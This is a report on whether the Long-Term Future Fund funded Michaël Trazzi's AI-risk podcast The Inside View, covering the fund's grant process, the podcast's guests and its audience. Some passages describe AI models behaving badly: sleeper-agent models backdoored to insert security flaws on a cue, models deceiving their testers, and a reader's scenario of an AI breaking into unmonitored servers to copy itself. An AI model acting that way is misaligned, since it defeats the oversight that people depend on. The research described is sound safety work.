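# The Long-Term Future Fund and Michaël Trazzi's podcast The Inside View

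## What are The Inside View and the Long-Term Future Fund?

The Inside View is a podcast and YouTube channel on which Michaël Trazzi interviews people about AI alignment and existential risk from AI. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes grants for work meant to improve humanity's long-run prospects, much of it on AI risk. It is one of several donor-supported funds run by EA Funds, which is part of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. The LTFF specialised in small independent projects like Trazzi's, which is why the question of a grant around 2022 arises.

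### The podcast

The Inside View began on 25 April 2021 with a 25-minute episode titled "Does the world really need another podcast?" The first guest, Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the open-source AI collective EleutherAI, appeared nine days later. Within the first year, Trazzi had recorded interviews on alignment as well as conversations on AI-generated art, brain-computer interfaces, NFTs and how to build a €25,000 computer for machine learning.

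Episodes of *The Inside View* are usually long one-to-one interviews. Most run for more than an hour, and the longest for over three. Many come out as video as well as audio, and Trazzi's notes often link to a transcript and list timestamped headings, so listeners can skip to a topic such as EU regulation of AI. He also asks some guests questions from Twitter. There are shorter pieces too, including conference interviews about a single paper and a four-minute item on an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

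Trazzi writes on the podcast's website that its goal is to create a place where people "discuss their inside views about existential risk ...". The term comes from forecasting, where taking an inside view means predicting from an understanding of the details of the problem. Taking an outside view, also called reference class forecasting, means predicting from how similar past situations turned out. For example, a writer could form an inside view of how long a book will take by considering the number of chapters, the research each one needs and the free evenings in a week. The writer could form an outside view by looking up how long comparable authors spent on comparable books, which would probably give a later date.

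Choosing between the inside and outside views is harder with AI. There is no record of machines that surpassed people at everything, so anyone taking the outside view must pick a comparison, such as earlier technologies or earlier jumps in economic growth, and much of the answer depends on that choice. The inside view, which reasons from how AI systems learn and what they might come to do, avoids this problem, but the argument is long and other people cannot easily check it. In September 2022 Trazzi discussed both approaches with Alex Lawsen, an adviser at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, including why fitting curves to economic growth is not enough to forecast artificial general intelligence and what had moved Lawsen to develop his own inside views. A long interview suits this material because the host can keep asking for the reasons behind a view.

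Trazzi described a second aim in the notes to a May 2023 episode with Breandan Considine, a doctoral student at McGill University. He wrote that he sometimes invites guests with different inside views so that people in the AI community talk to each other more and coordinate better. Success at this is harder to measure than success at warning the public. Considine was much more optimistic about AI than most alignment researchers, and Trazzi disagreed with many of his assumptions. He published the conversation anyway because he thought it important for understanding how software engineers and researchers in symbolic reasoning (AI based on explicit rules and symbols) regard progress in deep learning.

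### The fund and its money

In a 2023 post for donors, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) managers Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh used the same term, writing that they tried to be very willing to fund "weird things" if their own inside views suggested a large benefit for the long-term future. They specialised in early-stage projects and mostly left established organisations to other funders. EA Funds counts more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, worth just under $35M in total.

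In 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund's managers named advanced AI and pandemics as the risks that concerned them most. They also said they would promote longtermist ideas, which give great moral weight to the lives of future generations. That goal leaves room for media work as well as research.

The fund is closing. Parikh (2026) announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the fund's managers were stepping back and would direct about $2.8M of the remaining balance to existing applications and longtermist projects. About $0.9M more goes to the Transformative AI Fund, a successor that EA Funds launched in August 2026 with a new full-time team.

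Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker, was by far the fund's biggest donor. It provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, according to *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the payout report for January 2022 to April 2023. A payout report is a published list of grants, with written reasons for some of them. The two organisations also shared people, including Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF and worked for Open Philanthropy. In 2023 EA Funds announced that the two organisations would separate and that Bergal was due to step down as chair. Open Philanthropy agreed to add two dollars for every dollar that small donors gave during a six-month transition, up to $3.5M.

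All donations to the LTFF went to grants, because EA Funds raised money for its running costs separately. The managers evened out their spending over a few months, but they generally did not save donations from a good year for a bad one, so they had to be more selective about grants when donations fell.

The people making these choices did so part-time. Bergal (2023) wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the work usually took three to ten hours a week, and that EA Funds had only one full-time employee, Parikh. In mid-2023 the LTFF had four permanent fund managers, including Bergal and Parikh, and five temporary "guest" managers. Parikh has since explained that the fund wanted to rely on people who spent most of their working lives on the things it paid for, such as safety research or running organisations, and only a minority of their time on grantmaking. This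 arrangement slowed decisions. Bergal thought it poorly suited to the number of applications arriving, and apologised to applicants for the fund's unreliability after late 2022. The median wait for an answer over the sixteen months covered by the payout report was 29 days, but some applicants waited far longer.

### From application to grant

Until Bergal became chair in February 2021, the fund took applications in three rounds a year. Bergal then replaced the rounds with a form that anyone could fill in at any time. The chair assigned each application to one fund manager, the "principal investigator", who weighed its likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, and gave it a score between −5 and +5. Other managers could also score it. The fund approved the grant if the average score cleared a threshold.

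In practice there was often little to average, because by 2023 a single manager looked at most applications, with Bergal providing what she called a second eye. She wrote that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". The outcome therefore depended a good deal on which manager picked up an application and what that person was prepared to believe.

The fund's managers did not always agree with the applicants they supported. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, recommended $220,000 for a year of research by the alignment researcher Alexander Turner, though he disagreed "on an inside-view level" with the direction Turner had taken for most of his career. Habryka still counted the fund's support for Turner among its best grants of recent years, because the work was good and had convinced him that he was at least partly wrong about the direction.

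The size of each grant was checked separately. The assigned manager reviewed the applicant's budget and adjusted it based on the market rate for similar work. The fund's chair and the director of EA Funds, at that time Bergal and Parikh, then reviewed the figure. Both were fund managers themselves, so this second review was internal.

As a rule of thumb, the managers offered roughly 70% of what a person would earn in industry for personal pay, especially to new and unproven grantees. For example, if an applicant could earn $100,000 a year doing similar work for a company in the same city, 70% would be $70,000 a year, or $35,000 for a six-month project. The manager would grant a request close to $35,000. If the applicant asked for $50,000, the manager would consider reducing it, taking the applicant's track record into account. If the applicant asked for $20,000, the manager might offer more,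 though Bergal and colleagues noted that upward adjustments were less likely than downward ones.

The reasoning behind the discount was that pay far below the market would drive capable people into industry, while full market pay would attract people who wanted money with little supervision. Habryka thought pay should be 20% to 40% higher for self-employed people because they cover their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, taking a great deal of effective altruist funding with it, he was no longer sure that the fund should pay this well. The rule covers only pay. A grant could include other costs, such as travel or office space, so its total does not show what the recipient earned.

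### How hard it was to get a grant

Between January 2022 and April 2023, the fund paid out 327 grants worth $12.16M, an average of about $37,000. Its managers had recommended slightly more, $13.0M. (The header of the payout report has a third figure, $12.6M.) They accepted 37.4% of all applications, or 50.0% excluding desk rejections, which are applications turned down without a full evaluation. These rates imply that about a quarter of applications were desk-rejected.

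A slightly different count gives a lower success rate of 30%. According to Bergal, the fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants from March 2022 to March 2023. The applications received would include any that were withdrawn or still awaiting a decision, which may explain the lower rate. On either count, a serious applicant had a reasonable chance of getting a grant. The fund had also grown quickly since 2020, when it made 34 grants from 211 applications.

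Grants became harder to get during the period. Before November 2022, an application needed an average score of 2.0. The managers then raised the threshold to 2.5 because less money was available for projects concerned with the long-term future, and by the time of their 2023 post to donors it was 2.9. A common borderline applicant was a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wanted to do independent research in an important field, but whose particular proposal did not excite the managers. Zhang thought the median application of this sort would score just above 2.0 and a little below 2.5.

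Bergal and colleagues estimated that if the new bar had applied earlier in 2022, the fund would not have made 28% of its earlier grants. This is a share of grants, not of money, and the share of money could be quite different if the weaker applications were also smaller. The estimate also assumes, as they stated, that managers' scores meant the same thing throughout. There is some reason to doubt this, because Zhang and Parikh explained that managers scored carefully only near the threshold, since their main concern was whether an application would pass. A manager who gave a project 2.4 in the spring of 2022 was deciding whether it cleared 2.0 and had no reason to consider whether it would clear 2.5.

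The growth in applications also led the fund to change what it made public. After a payout report on grants through 2021, Bergal stopped requiring detailed reports so that managers could spend their time on evaluation, and the fund turned to an online grants database instead. Bergal also stopped requiring every grantee to accept public reporting, believing this brought in better applications, but acknowledged that others might reasonably disagree with the tradeoff. Among grantees from January 2022 to April 2023, 52 asked the fund not to include public reports on their grants, which totaled $1.41M. The payout report lists many grants from those months as "Anonymous", with only a short description of the purpose, an amount and a month.

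## Did the fund pay for the podcast, how much and for what?

It is unclear whether the LTFF ever paid for *The Inside View*. The fund's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023 lists no grant under Trazzi's name, and he does not mention one on the podcast's website, in its episode notes or in his later funding applications. But dozens of grantees in those months asked the fund to keep their grants out of its public reports, so he could have received one that isn't listed.

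### What Trazzi has said about his funding

On the podcast's website, Trazzi invites people to support his work through PayPal, cryptocurrency, Patreon (where fans pay creators monthly) or Manifund (where projects seek charitable funding publicly), but he does not list past funders. He also recommends an interview with Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, so the page dates from late 2023 at the earliest. By then a grant from 2022 could easily have run out.

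The episode notes are closer to the period in question, but Trazzi did not credit any funder in his 2022 notes, so the LTFF's absence from them is only weak evidence that it did not pay for the podcast. He started thanking supporters in mid-2023, naming 12 Patreon subscribers in the notes to an interview with the alignment researcher Jesse Hoogland and 15 in the notes to a later episode. Both lists included Hoogland and two other guests, Emil Wallner and Vincent Weisser.

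Weisser's episode, also from mid-2023, was about funding AI alignment research. He and Trazzi discussed the difficulty of evaluating grants, the diversity of funding sources and retroactive funding, which means paying for work after it has proved useful. The listed topics don't include the podcast's finances. Those may have come up in a later episode, "Podcast Retrospective and Next Steps", which Trazzi published without notes.

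Trazzi was more specific in early 2024, when he asked Manifund's donors for up to $40,000 to cover a year of work in *Making 52 AI Alignment Video Explainers and Podcasts*. The only other income he mentioned was about $100 a month from 16 Patreon supporters, so an LTFF grant probably wasn't paying his salary at the time. He could still have received one earlier, since he was describing his current income and had no need to mention an old grant.

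In a second application, *Grow an AI safety TikTok channel to reach tens of millions*, from August 2025, Trazzi wrote that he had raised $143,000 in the previous twelve months for a documentary on SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Most of it came through Manifund, and $20,000 came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology. He again did not mention the LTFF, but a grant from 2022 would have been too old to include.

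Trazzi's record of disclosing his funding is mixed, so it does not settle the matter either. He has published detailed accounts of some projects, and in 2025 he pressed the makers of another AI documentary to say how much they had raised and how much of it was private, which suggests he would disclose a grant. But when he reported that Manifund and "a private donor" had covered $4,500 of the cost of a video about a hunger strike at Google DeepMind, he did not name the donor. He also lowered the target for his TikTok application because the work was going to get money from outside Manifund, and did not name that source in the application.

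In 2022 Trazzi wrote on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, about other people's grants from the Future Fund, FTX's charitable arm, without mentioning any grant of his own. He suggested that stories about free spending in effective altruism had spread partly because so many people at its conferences were grantees, and partly because the Future Fund had not published its rejection rate. He found it helpful to learn that the Future Fund had turned down over 95% of applications in a recent open call.

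### What the fund published

The Long-Term Future Fund's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, the best place to look for a grant around 2022, does not list Trazzi as a grantee. A third-party copy of the fund's grants database has no entry for him either, but this is weaker evidence because the copy may be incomplete or out of date.

The official version, EA Funds' *Grants Database*, lists 1,591 grants from 2017 to 2025, including those from EA Funds' other funds. Visitors can filter the list by fund, date, grantee and size, or download it as a spreadsheet. Searching by surname is best because Trazzi also goes by Michaël Rubens Trazzi and some lists may drop the accent from his first name. A match would show that he received a public grant, but he could have received a private one even if the search finds nothing.

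Earlier reports could also include a grant to the podcast, which began in 2021. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) covers 27 grants worth $1,650,795, but its payout date was 2 April 2021, about three weeks before the first episode, so none of them could have been to continue an existing podcast. An early grant would more likely be in the reports from July and December 2021.

### Why a grant could be missing

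Public reporting had been optional since 2021. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees opted out, equivalent to about one in six of the grants the fund paid. Their grants were equivalent to about 12% of the money and averaged about $27,000, which is less than the average for all grants and a plausible sum for one person's project. A private grant could be missing from the fund's list or appear there anonymously. Crediting Trazzi with an anonymous entry that sounds like a podcast would be a mistake, because other people were also applying for money to explain AI risk.

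The fund could also consider a project without paying for it. During the same period, it passed two applications worth $501,000 in total to other funders. These averaged about $250,000, far more than Trazzi later requested for a full year, so his podcast was probably not one of them.

Grantees continued to opt out of public reports after 2023. In a later payout report, which ivy.fm's *Podcasts about ltff* reproduces, 13 grantees with a total of $529,819, an average of about $41,000 each, had asked for no public report.

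There are good reasons to allow this. Someone who works for an AI company or a government may not want their employer to know they applied for money to leave. Others may not want strangers to know what they earn, or may worry about a public link to effective altruism. Some of these people might not have applied if the fund had insisted on publication.

If a grant is private, donors cannot see where that part of their money went, and other funders may not know that the project already has support. Private grants also make it harder to work out what the fund did as a whole. When a commenter on the April 2023 report asked how much went to each cause, a representative of the Long-Term Future Fund replied that there was no good breakdown. An outsider compiling one from the published list would miss the private grants.

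Keeping a grant private is harder to defend for a podcast than for a student's tuition. Listeners rely on the host to choose guests and decide which of their claims to challenge, so they may reasonably want to know if the money comes from a fund with strong views on the subject. Even if the funder never interferes, a host who hopes for another grant might be a little gentler with the fund's friends. There is no sign that this happened on *The Inside View*, but if the fund did pay for it privately, listeners could not take that into account.

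### How the fund judged similar work

No written explanation from the fund's managers for supporting Trazzi has come to light. They did explain a grant to a similar podcast, AXRP, on which Daniel Filan interviews researchers about reducing existential risk from AI. In AXRP's *Supporting the podcast*, Filan credits the LTFF and Lightspeed Grants, another grant programme, with past support. He also asks listeners to contribute, partly to avoid depending on a few funders and partly to show funders that people find the podcast useful.

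Bergal's case for AXRP was that informal conversation conveys things research papers tend to leave out, such as why researchers chose a problem and how confident they are in their approach. This matters most to people deciding what to work on. They can learn from a paper that a method worked on certain tests, but they also need to know whether its inventor expects it to work on much more capable systems, and why.

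Some of Trazzi's interviews do this. He spoke to Collin Burns, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, about a paper on using language models' internal activity to find the knowledge they contain. They also discussed how Burns became convinced that alignment mattered, why he was optimistic, and why the paper did not offer a complete solution. Bergal's argument would fit that episode well, but not the one on building a €25,000 computer.

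A drawback of informal talk is that people speak less carefully than they write. After an interview with the forecaster Peter Wildeford about nuclear risk, Trazzi asked readers not to quote Wildeford's probabilities, calling them "armchair forecasting". He wanted guests to be able to share their intuitions without having to be extra careful. Bergal had much the same benefit in mind, but listeners can come away with a number that the guest would not defend in print.

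A similar problem arose with Trazzi's interview of Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers. In a discussion collected in *All of Michaël Trazzi's Comments + Replies*, Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out errors in the figures Trazzi had quoted from it. Correcting one of them meant choosing between quoting Grace exactly and giving her actual numbers. Trazzi advised anyone doing quantitative work to use the survey's written report instead.

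AXRP's grant was $23,544 for 12 episodes, or $1,962 each. Trazzi's 2024 request came to about $770 per video, but his plan included short explainers as well as interviews. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) put its 2022 spending at about $10 million across some 250 grants, so a grant the size of AXRP's would have been about a quarter of one percent of that year's total.

Paying a famous host is a much more expensive way to reach people. On the EA Forum, Trazzi asked whether anyone had compared the value of funding new podcasts with persuading established ones to cover more important subjects. He thought that $20,000 to $100,000 per episode might be enough to get Lex Fridman to interview more speakers from effective altruism, and he put Fridman's audience at between one and ten million per episode. At those prices, one Fridman episode would cost as much as 10 to 51 episodes of AXRP. It would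 reach far more people, but most of them would not be choosing a research career, and Bergal's argument is strongest for people who are.

Bergal's reasons for AXRP did not depend on a calculation of this kind, which was normal for the fund. The representative who answered questions about the April 2023 report guessed that managers made explicit numerical estimates for only 5% to 20% of grants. Each manager decided whether an estimate was worthwhile, and one who handled many similar applications had little reason to repeat it each time. So even a published grant to Trazzi might not have included an estimate of its expected benefits.

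The fund's interest in media began before AXRP. The third-party copy of its database lists about $39,000 for Robert Miles in the April 2019 round. Miles makes videos that explain AI safety to the public, first for the YouTube channel Computerphile and later for his own, so his work is closer to the explainers that Trazzi began making in 2023 than to a research interview. Trazzi interviewed him in 2022, and much of the first half hour was about YouTube.

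These grants show that the fund was willing to pay for podcasts and videos about AI risk, but not why it would have backed Trazzi, because its reasons for a grant could have little to do with the project's subject. In *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), for example, the managers said they were funding Ought, a non-profit that tried to apply alignment ideas in practice, partly because it got almost all of its money from two sources and wanted more sources. They had made an earlier grant to Ought even though they thought it needed staff more than money, partly to show other applicants what kind of organisation they were likely to support.

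## What did the podcast produce, and who were its guests?

Trazzi released about eight audio episodes in 2021 and about 15 in 2022. He released them faster in 2023, when he also began making video explainers. These counts are approximate because the feed of The Inside View, as of April 2024, dates only its newest entry, so the years of the others must be inferred from their order and a few clues in their notes. The 2022 episodes seem to run from Emil Wallner's, on building a computer for machine learning, to the second of two with Ethan Caballero, who studies AI scaling. The next two entries, with the alignment researchers David Krueger and Victoria Krakovna, may have come out in late 2022 or early 2023, so the 2022 total could be as high as 17.

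A typical 2022 episode lasted about an hour and a half, judging by the last heading in its outline. Caballero's second interview took less than 25 minutes, while those with Connor Leahy and the video-maker Robert Miles each lasted more than two hours and forty minutes. In 2021 Trazzi had covered psychedelics, prosthetic hands and the economics of AI, which he explained with about 30 diagrams. From Caballero's first interview onwards, though, nearly every guest talked about progress in AI or its dangers.

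Most of the 2022 interviews have transcripts, but these aren't always accurate. Trazzi apologised to one reader for the "terrible typos" in an AI-generated transcript. In the transcript of Caballero's interview, the staff of an OpenAI team leave because they "became philanthropic". This should presumably be "became Anthropic", a reference to the AI company that former OpenAI employees founded.

Even if the podcast received a grant around 2022, the grant may not have caused the higher output that followed. Trazzi might have made the same episodes without the money, and several new AI models that spring had given him plenty to ask about.

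### Three interviews from 2022

Caballero was a master's student at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and came on to discuss scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's performance changes with more computing power, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). In The Inside View's *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*, he distinguished upstream performance, how well a model does at its training task (such as predicting the next word), from downstream performance, how well it does at the things people want it for. He wanted to predict downstream performance, while most researchers could predict only upstream performance.

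He also explained a result DeepMind had just published with its Chinchilla model. Researchers had believed that with a billion times more computing power, they should make the model a million times larger and the dataset a thousand times larger. Chinchilla suggested that the two should grow at the same rate, which in this example means about 32,000 times each. Developers would therefore run short of text and code sooner than expected, though YouTube would still have plenty of video. Caballero's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, was 2040. He gave a 10% chance of it by about 2035.

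Caballero had a more unusual view of alignment. He thought all of it came down to finding and fixing whatever does not steadily improve as models grow. For example, a model might become easier to understand for a long time, then harder once it used concepts beyond human comprehension. Trazzi pointed out that failing to improve is different from getting worse, and asked whether research on scaling might do harm by speeding up AI. Caballero replied that alignment researchers need the same formulas to know whether a fix that works now will still work on a model with a trillion parameters. He accepted that this requires something to measure, and that it is hard to design a test for a model trying to deceive its testers.

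Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, discussed its 2022 survey of what machine learning researchers believed. The project wrote to half of the researchers with papers at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and Grace recalled in *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI* that roughly 15% replied. With so few replies, the results could be skewed if people who already worried about AI were more likely to reply.

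AI Impacts asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. One group of researchers named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this. A second group received years and estimated the probability for each. A third group forecast the full automation of labour, when AI can do every job, and gave much later dates. Grace considered the two outcomes quite similar, so the gap suggests that the forecasts depended heavily on the question's wording.

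Many of the researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. They also took alignment more seriously than researchers in an earlier survey had. Grace said in conversation that the share who gave it the highest rating for importance had risen from 5% to 20%, and the share who thought it much harder than other problems had risen from 9% to 26%. Only 8% gave the highest rating to the value of working on it now, up from 1%.

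Grace put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 7% and doubted that AI developers were in an arms race. In a classic arms race, each side has a reason to build more weapons whatever the other does. But if the winner of a race to advanced AI is also destroyed, each side may do better by holding back.

Blake Richards, an assistant professor at McGill University and Mila, was not really concerned about existential risk from AI. He started his argument from the "no free lunch" theorem, a proof that no learning algorithm can beat all others across all possible tasks. Richards acknowledged that "all possible tasks" includes bizarre ones nobody cares about, so the theorem does not rule out a system that is good at everything people want. He doubted such a system on intuition, and expected AI to become good at a remarkably wide range of things, but not all of them.

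This mattered to Richards because many arguments about AI risk involve a system that improves itself until it is better than people at everything. He thought an AI that was good at writing AI code would produce a successor that was better at writing code, but not necessarily at anything else. He expected the successor to have no particular talent for manipulating the people trying to control it. He said he might change his mind if larger models with the same design and kind of data stopped showing silly behaviour, however hard people looked for it.

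In *Blake Richards on Why He Is Skeptical of Existential Risk*, Trazzi explained that he saw value in talking to researchers "outside of the AI Alignment bubble", learning which arguments they accepted, and finding out what would convince them that existential risk was worth thinking about. One reader replied that a better reason for the interviews was that the sceptics might be right. Trazzi answered that talking to several of them had already shown him where alignment arguments might be wrong or overconfident.

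Another reader agreed with most of what Richards had said but did not find it reassuring. The reader argued that an AI that was good only at coding could break into poorly monitored servers, run copies of itself there and take its time to plan, without manipulating anyone. This seems a strong reply, because it accepts Richards's premise that AI skills are narrow. The reader also thought that AI could be dangerous without improving itself, if it became much more capable than humanity.

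### The other guests

On the podcast's website, Trazzi recommends the episodes with Collin Burns, David Krueger and Neel Nanda to people interested in alignment research. Krueger, then an assistant professor at Cambridge, had no research agenda as such and let his seven doctoral students direct their own. He and Trazzi spent much of the episode discussing how to get academics to work on alignment. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, explained mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network do. One difficulty is superposition, where a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

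Victoria Krakovna, also of DeepMind, discussed how far its alignment team agreed with arguments that AGI would ruin the world. Evan Hubinger appeared in 2021 and again in early 2024, when he led an Anthropic team that tested alignment methods for weaknesses. The second interview was about "sleeper agents", models that his team trained to misbehave on a cue, for example by inserting security flaws into code when the year was 2024. The team then tried to remove the behaviour with adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that trigger it and train the model to respond well to them. This sometimes made the hidden behaviour more robust, the result Hubinger found most surprising.

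For AI governance, Trazzi recommends Grace, Shahar Avin and Holly Elmore. Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, runs workshops in which people play governments and technology companies. In *Shahar Avin on How to Strategically Regulate Advanced AI*, he and Trazzi discussed how lessons from these games might apply to real policy. Elmore had organised two protests and was leading the American side of the pause campaign. Trazzi asked her what would persuade the head of an AI company to stop, and whether a pause would still be possible once people had AI girlfriends.

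Several guests, including Richards, were sceptical about AI risk or scaling. Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Columbia University, argued against "scaling maximalism", the idea that making current models bigger is all that AI needs. He said that the image generators of 2022 struggled to draw a horse riding an astronaut because their training data biased them towards more common scenes. He also mentioned the Wozniak test, in which a machine must walk into a room, find the coffee maker and brew a good cup.

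A reader of *Raphaël Millière on Generalization and Scaling Maximalism* found it odd to feel safe because AI researchers were not reaching their goal fast enough. Trazzi disagreed with Millière on most topics but defended him, saying the position made sense for someone who did not expect such systems in his lifetime and gave a lot of moral weight to nearer problems.

### From interviews to explainers

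The audio feed has about two dozen entries for 2023. Trazzi tried a new format that spring with an explainer on an essay by Richard Ngo, who proposed describing AI systems by how long they can compete with people. A "one-minute AGI" would beat most human experts at most cognitive tasks if everyone had a minute for each task, and a "one-month AGI" would do so if everyone had a month.

In July 2023 Trazzi challenged himself to publish a video a day, though he missed some days. He recorded short interviews at ICML, each about one paper, and filmed Nina Rimsky, a software engineer, two days after hearing her explain AI deception at a party. He also released an interview with Aran Komatsuzaki, a researcher at EleutherAI, that he had recorded in June 2022 and kept putting off editing. By then it had some historical interest, because Komatsuzaki had been excited about InstructGPT, a forerunner of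 ChatGPT, months before ChatGPT came out.

Production quality varied. When Trazzi's camera battery died during his long conversation with Breandan Considine, he filled the gaps with AI-generated footage, with Considine's consent. The interview with the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach was a bigger project, with more than three hours of recording. Trazzi opened that episode, *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, by promising to find out what Bach actually believed and whether any events had changed his mind.

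In his funding application, Trazzi (2024) counted 49 video explainers and podcasts for 2023, about twice the number in the audio feed for that year. The rest were probably released only as video. Few of them can have been explainers, since he had published only five by early 2024.

### The audience

Most episodes had 500 to 1,000 plays, according to the same application. Trazzi counted a play as either a download or more than a minute of listening. Someone who heard two minutes of the three-hour Bach interview would therefore count the same as someone who heard all of it, as would an automatic download.

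He also gave figures for three popular episodes as of early 2024:

| Guest | Audio plays | Video views |
|---|---|---|
| Joscha Bach | 3,000 | 35,000 |
| Robert Miles | 1,300 | 35,000 |
| Connor Leahy | 1,200 | 16,000 |

These episodes had at least ten times as many views as plays, so the podcast's most popular interviews reached people mainly on YouTube. The five explainers had 1,000 to 5,000 views each. Adding plays to views would double-count anyone who used both, and neither figure measures how many people finished an episode.

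### After 2023

Trazzi planned to make 52 videos in 2024, but his five in the previous six weeks amounted to a rate of about 43 a year. In May and June he published 23 videos in a series of daily uploads, including eight walkthroughs of research papers and four animated explainers. He also talked to an AI therapist every day for a week and edited the conversations into 35 minutes of video.

That autumn he planned to go to San Francisco to meet people working on AI safety and record more interviews. His next big production was the documentary on SB 1047. Ryan Kidd, a donor to the 52-video project, earmarked his contribution for the film's minimal costs of $15,000.

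In August 2025 Trazzi turned to short clips for TikTok and YouTube. He reported 2.6 million views in the first two weeks and 2.4 million in the next two, and his TikTok following grew from 2,000 to 18,000. One clip of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, accounted for 1.2 million of those views. Most of the clips came from other people's interviews, so viewers were mostly not watching conversations from *The Inside View*. Trazzi reported 4.15 million minutes of total viewing on TikTok between mid-June and 10 September.

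Trazzi's video about the hunger strike at Google DeepMind had 87,000 views and 2,600 hours of watch time, or just under two minutes per view. About two weeks after it came out, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said he would pause AI development if everyone else did. Trazzi considered this the video's main impact, because friends at DeepMind had sent him comments about it and he assumed that staff had watched it. But a journalist could have asked Hassabis about a pause even without the video.

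The podcast appears to have stopped. In March 2026 the directory radio.fr listed 52 audio episodes of The Inside View. The latest was an August 2024 interview with the alignment researcher Owain Evans. Trazzi has also closed the 52-video project on Manifund.

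## How have donors and evaluators judged its value?

The LTFF has not published an evaluation of *The Inside View*. In 2023, a reader of Bergal and colleagues' payout report asked how recipients of "upskilling" grants, which pay people to learn new skills, had fared. A fund manager replied that nothing was public yet but that some retrospective evaluations were under way. These were to focus on upskilling grants, so they might not have covered a podcast. An outsider, Sempere (2021), had already used public information in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* to try to find out what had become of the fund's early grantees. Trazzi started the podcast too late to be among them.

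The public judgements come mainly from donors on Manifund in 2024 and two evaluators in 2025. Most of these judgements concern work Trazzi did after 2022, so they are only indirect evidence of what a 2022 grant would have bought.

### Donors on Manifund

Trazzi asked for $40,000 to make his 52 videos in 2024, and other people gave $13,769, according to the transactions on his Manifund profile. The profile also shows three $500 gifts from his own account, which bring the total to $15,269.

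Ryan Kidd gave $4,000 for the SB 1047 documentary, according to *SB-1047 Documentary* (Trazzi, 2025). Other people gave $9,769 for the videos, about a quarter of what Trazzi had asked for.

Trazzi had promised to make videos in proportion to the money he received, so half the funding would have paid for 26. At that rate, $9,769 would pay for about 13. He published 23 in May and June 2024 alone, so donors got more videos than they had paid for, though some were probably much quicker to make than a long interview.

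Austin Chen, who co-founded Manifund, gave a token amount to get the project past its $500 minimum. Chen had not listened to much of the podcast but thought the guests were good, and liked that Trazzi edited the episodes, provided transcripts and had kept going for a year. But the YouTube view counts were fairly low, and Chen was unsure whether the videos had helped anyone. Further research or more testimonials might have justified a much larger donation.

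Several listeners wrote testimonials on Trazzi's project page. Cameron Holmes, who had heard or watched most of the episodes, came to AI alignment as an outsider and credited the podcast with explaining the field's main ideas. Kunvar Thaman had listened to almost everything from 2022 and 2023, recommended many episodes to others and gave $500. Thaman thought the podcast was especially useful to people early in an AI safety career, and blamed its low view counts on marketing. Emil Wallner called it one of the best podcasts for the AI safety community.

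Wallner had been a guest twice and Holmes was a Patreon supporter, so neither was neutral. People who disliked the podcast also had little reason to visit its funding page. But Holmes described a specific benefit, which is more informative than general praise. Thaman's comment is one of the few pieces of public evidence about the 2022 episodes.

Trazzi expected that the project might fall short because he would underestimate how long a good video takes and have to make fewer, or because other commitments would use up his time. He did underestimate the time needed for the documentary, which took 27 weeks instead of six. He published a detailed account of what went wrong with the film, but his final report on the 52 videos consists of the words "closing project". Donors therefore have no final count of the videos or estimate of their effect.

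### The 2025 comparison of AI safety channels

In September 2025 Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, who recommends grants through Manifund, tried to measure the value of such videos in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025). They published it as a first step towards an equivalent of GiveWell, which compares charities by how much good they do per dollar. Chen wrote in Manifund's edition of the post that he wanted better estimates of the impact of the work Manifund funds.

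Both evaluators already knew Trazzi's work. Chen had helped fund the documentary and the TikTok project. Abramovitch had declined to support the TikTok project a month earlier, writing on Manifund that students or people in poorer countries could achieve the same impact for a quarter or a fifth of the cost. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, disagreed. Spartz had talked to about 100 people interested in this kind of media work and ranked Trazzi among the five most knowledgeable.

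The comparison's basic unit is the viewer minute, one minute of a video watched by one person. Abramovitch and Chen then adjusted it for quality:

Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the quality of the audience. A person picked at random from the world scores 1, and someone with more influence or at a turning point in their career scores higher. Qf is the fidelity of the message, which covers its importance and how well the video conveys it. The average Robert Miles video scores 1, so if you would swap two minutes of another video for one minute of a Miles video, the other video scores 0.5. Qm is how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear, from −1 for the exact opposite to 1 for a perfect match. Dividing the result by the cost gives quality-adjusted viewer minutes per dollar.

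For example, if 10,000 people start a one-hour interview and watch 12% of it on average, which is Trazzi's figure for his most viewed podcasts, they watch 72,000 minutes in total. If the interview cost $1,000, that is 72 minutes per dollar. Multiplying by a combined quality score of 0.2 gives about 14 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, while a score of 2.7 gives about 194. Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels achieved 150 to 300, so the same interview could look like a poor or good use of money depending on its score.

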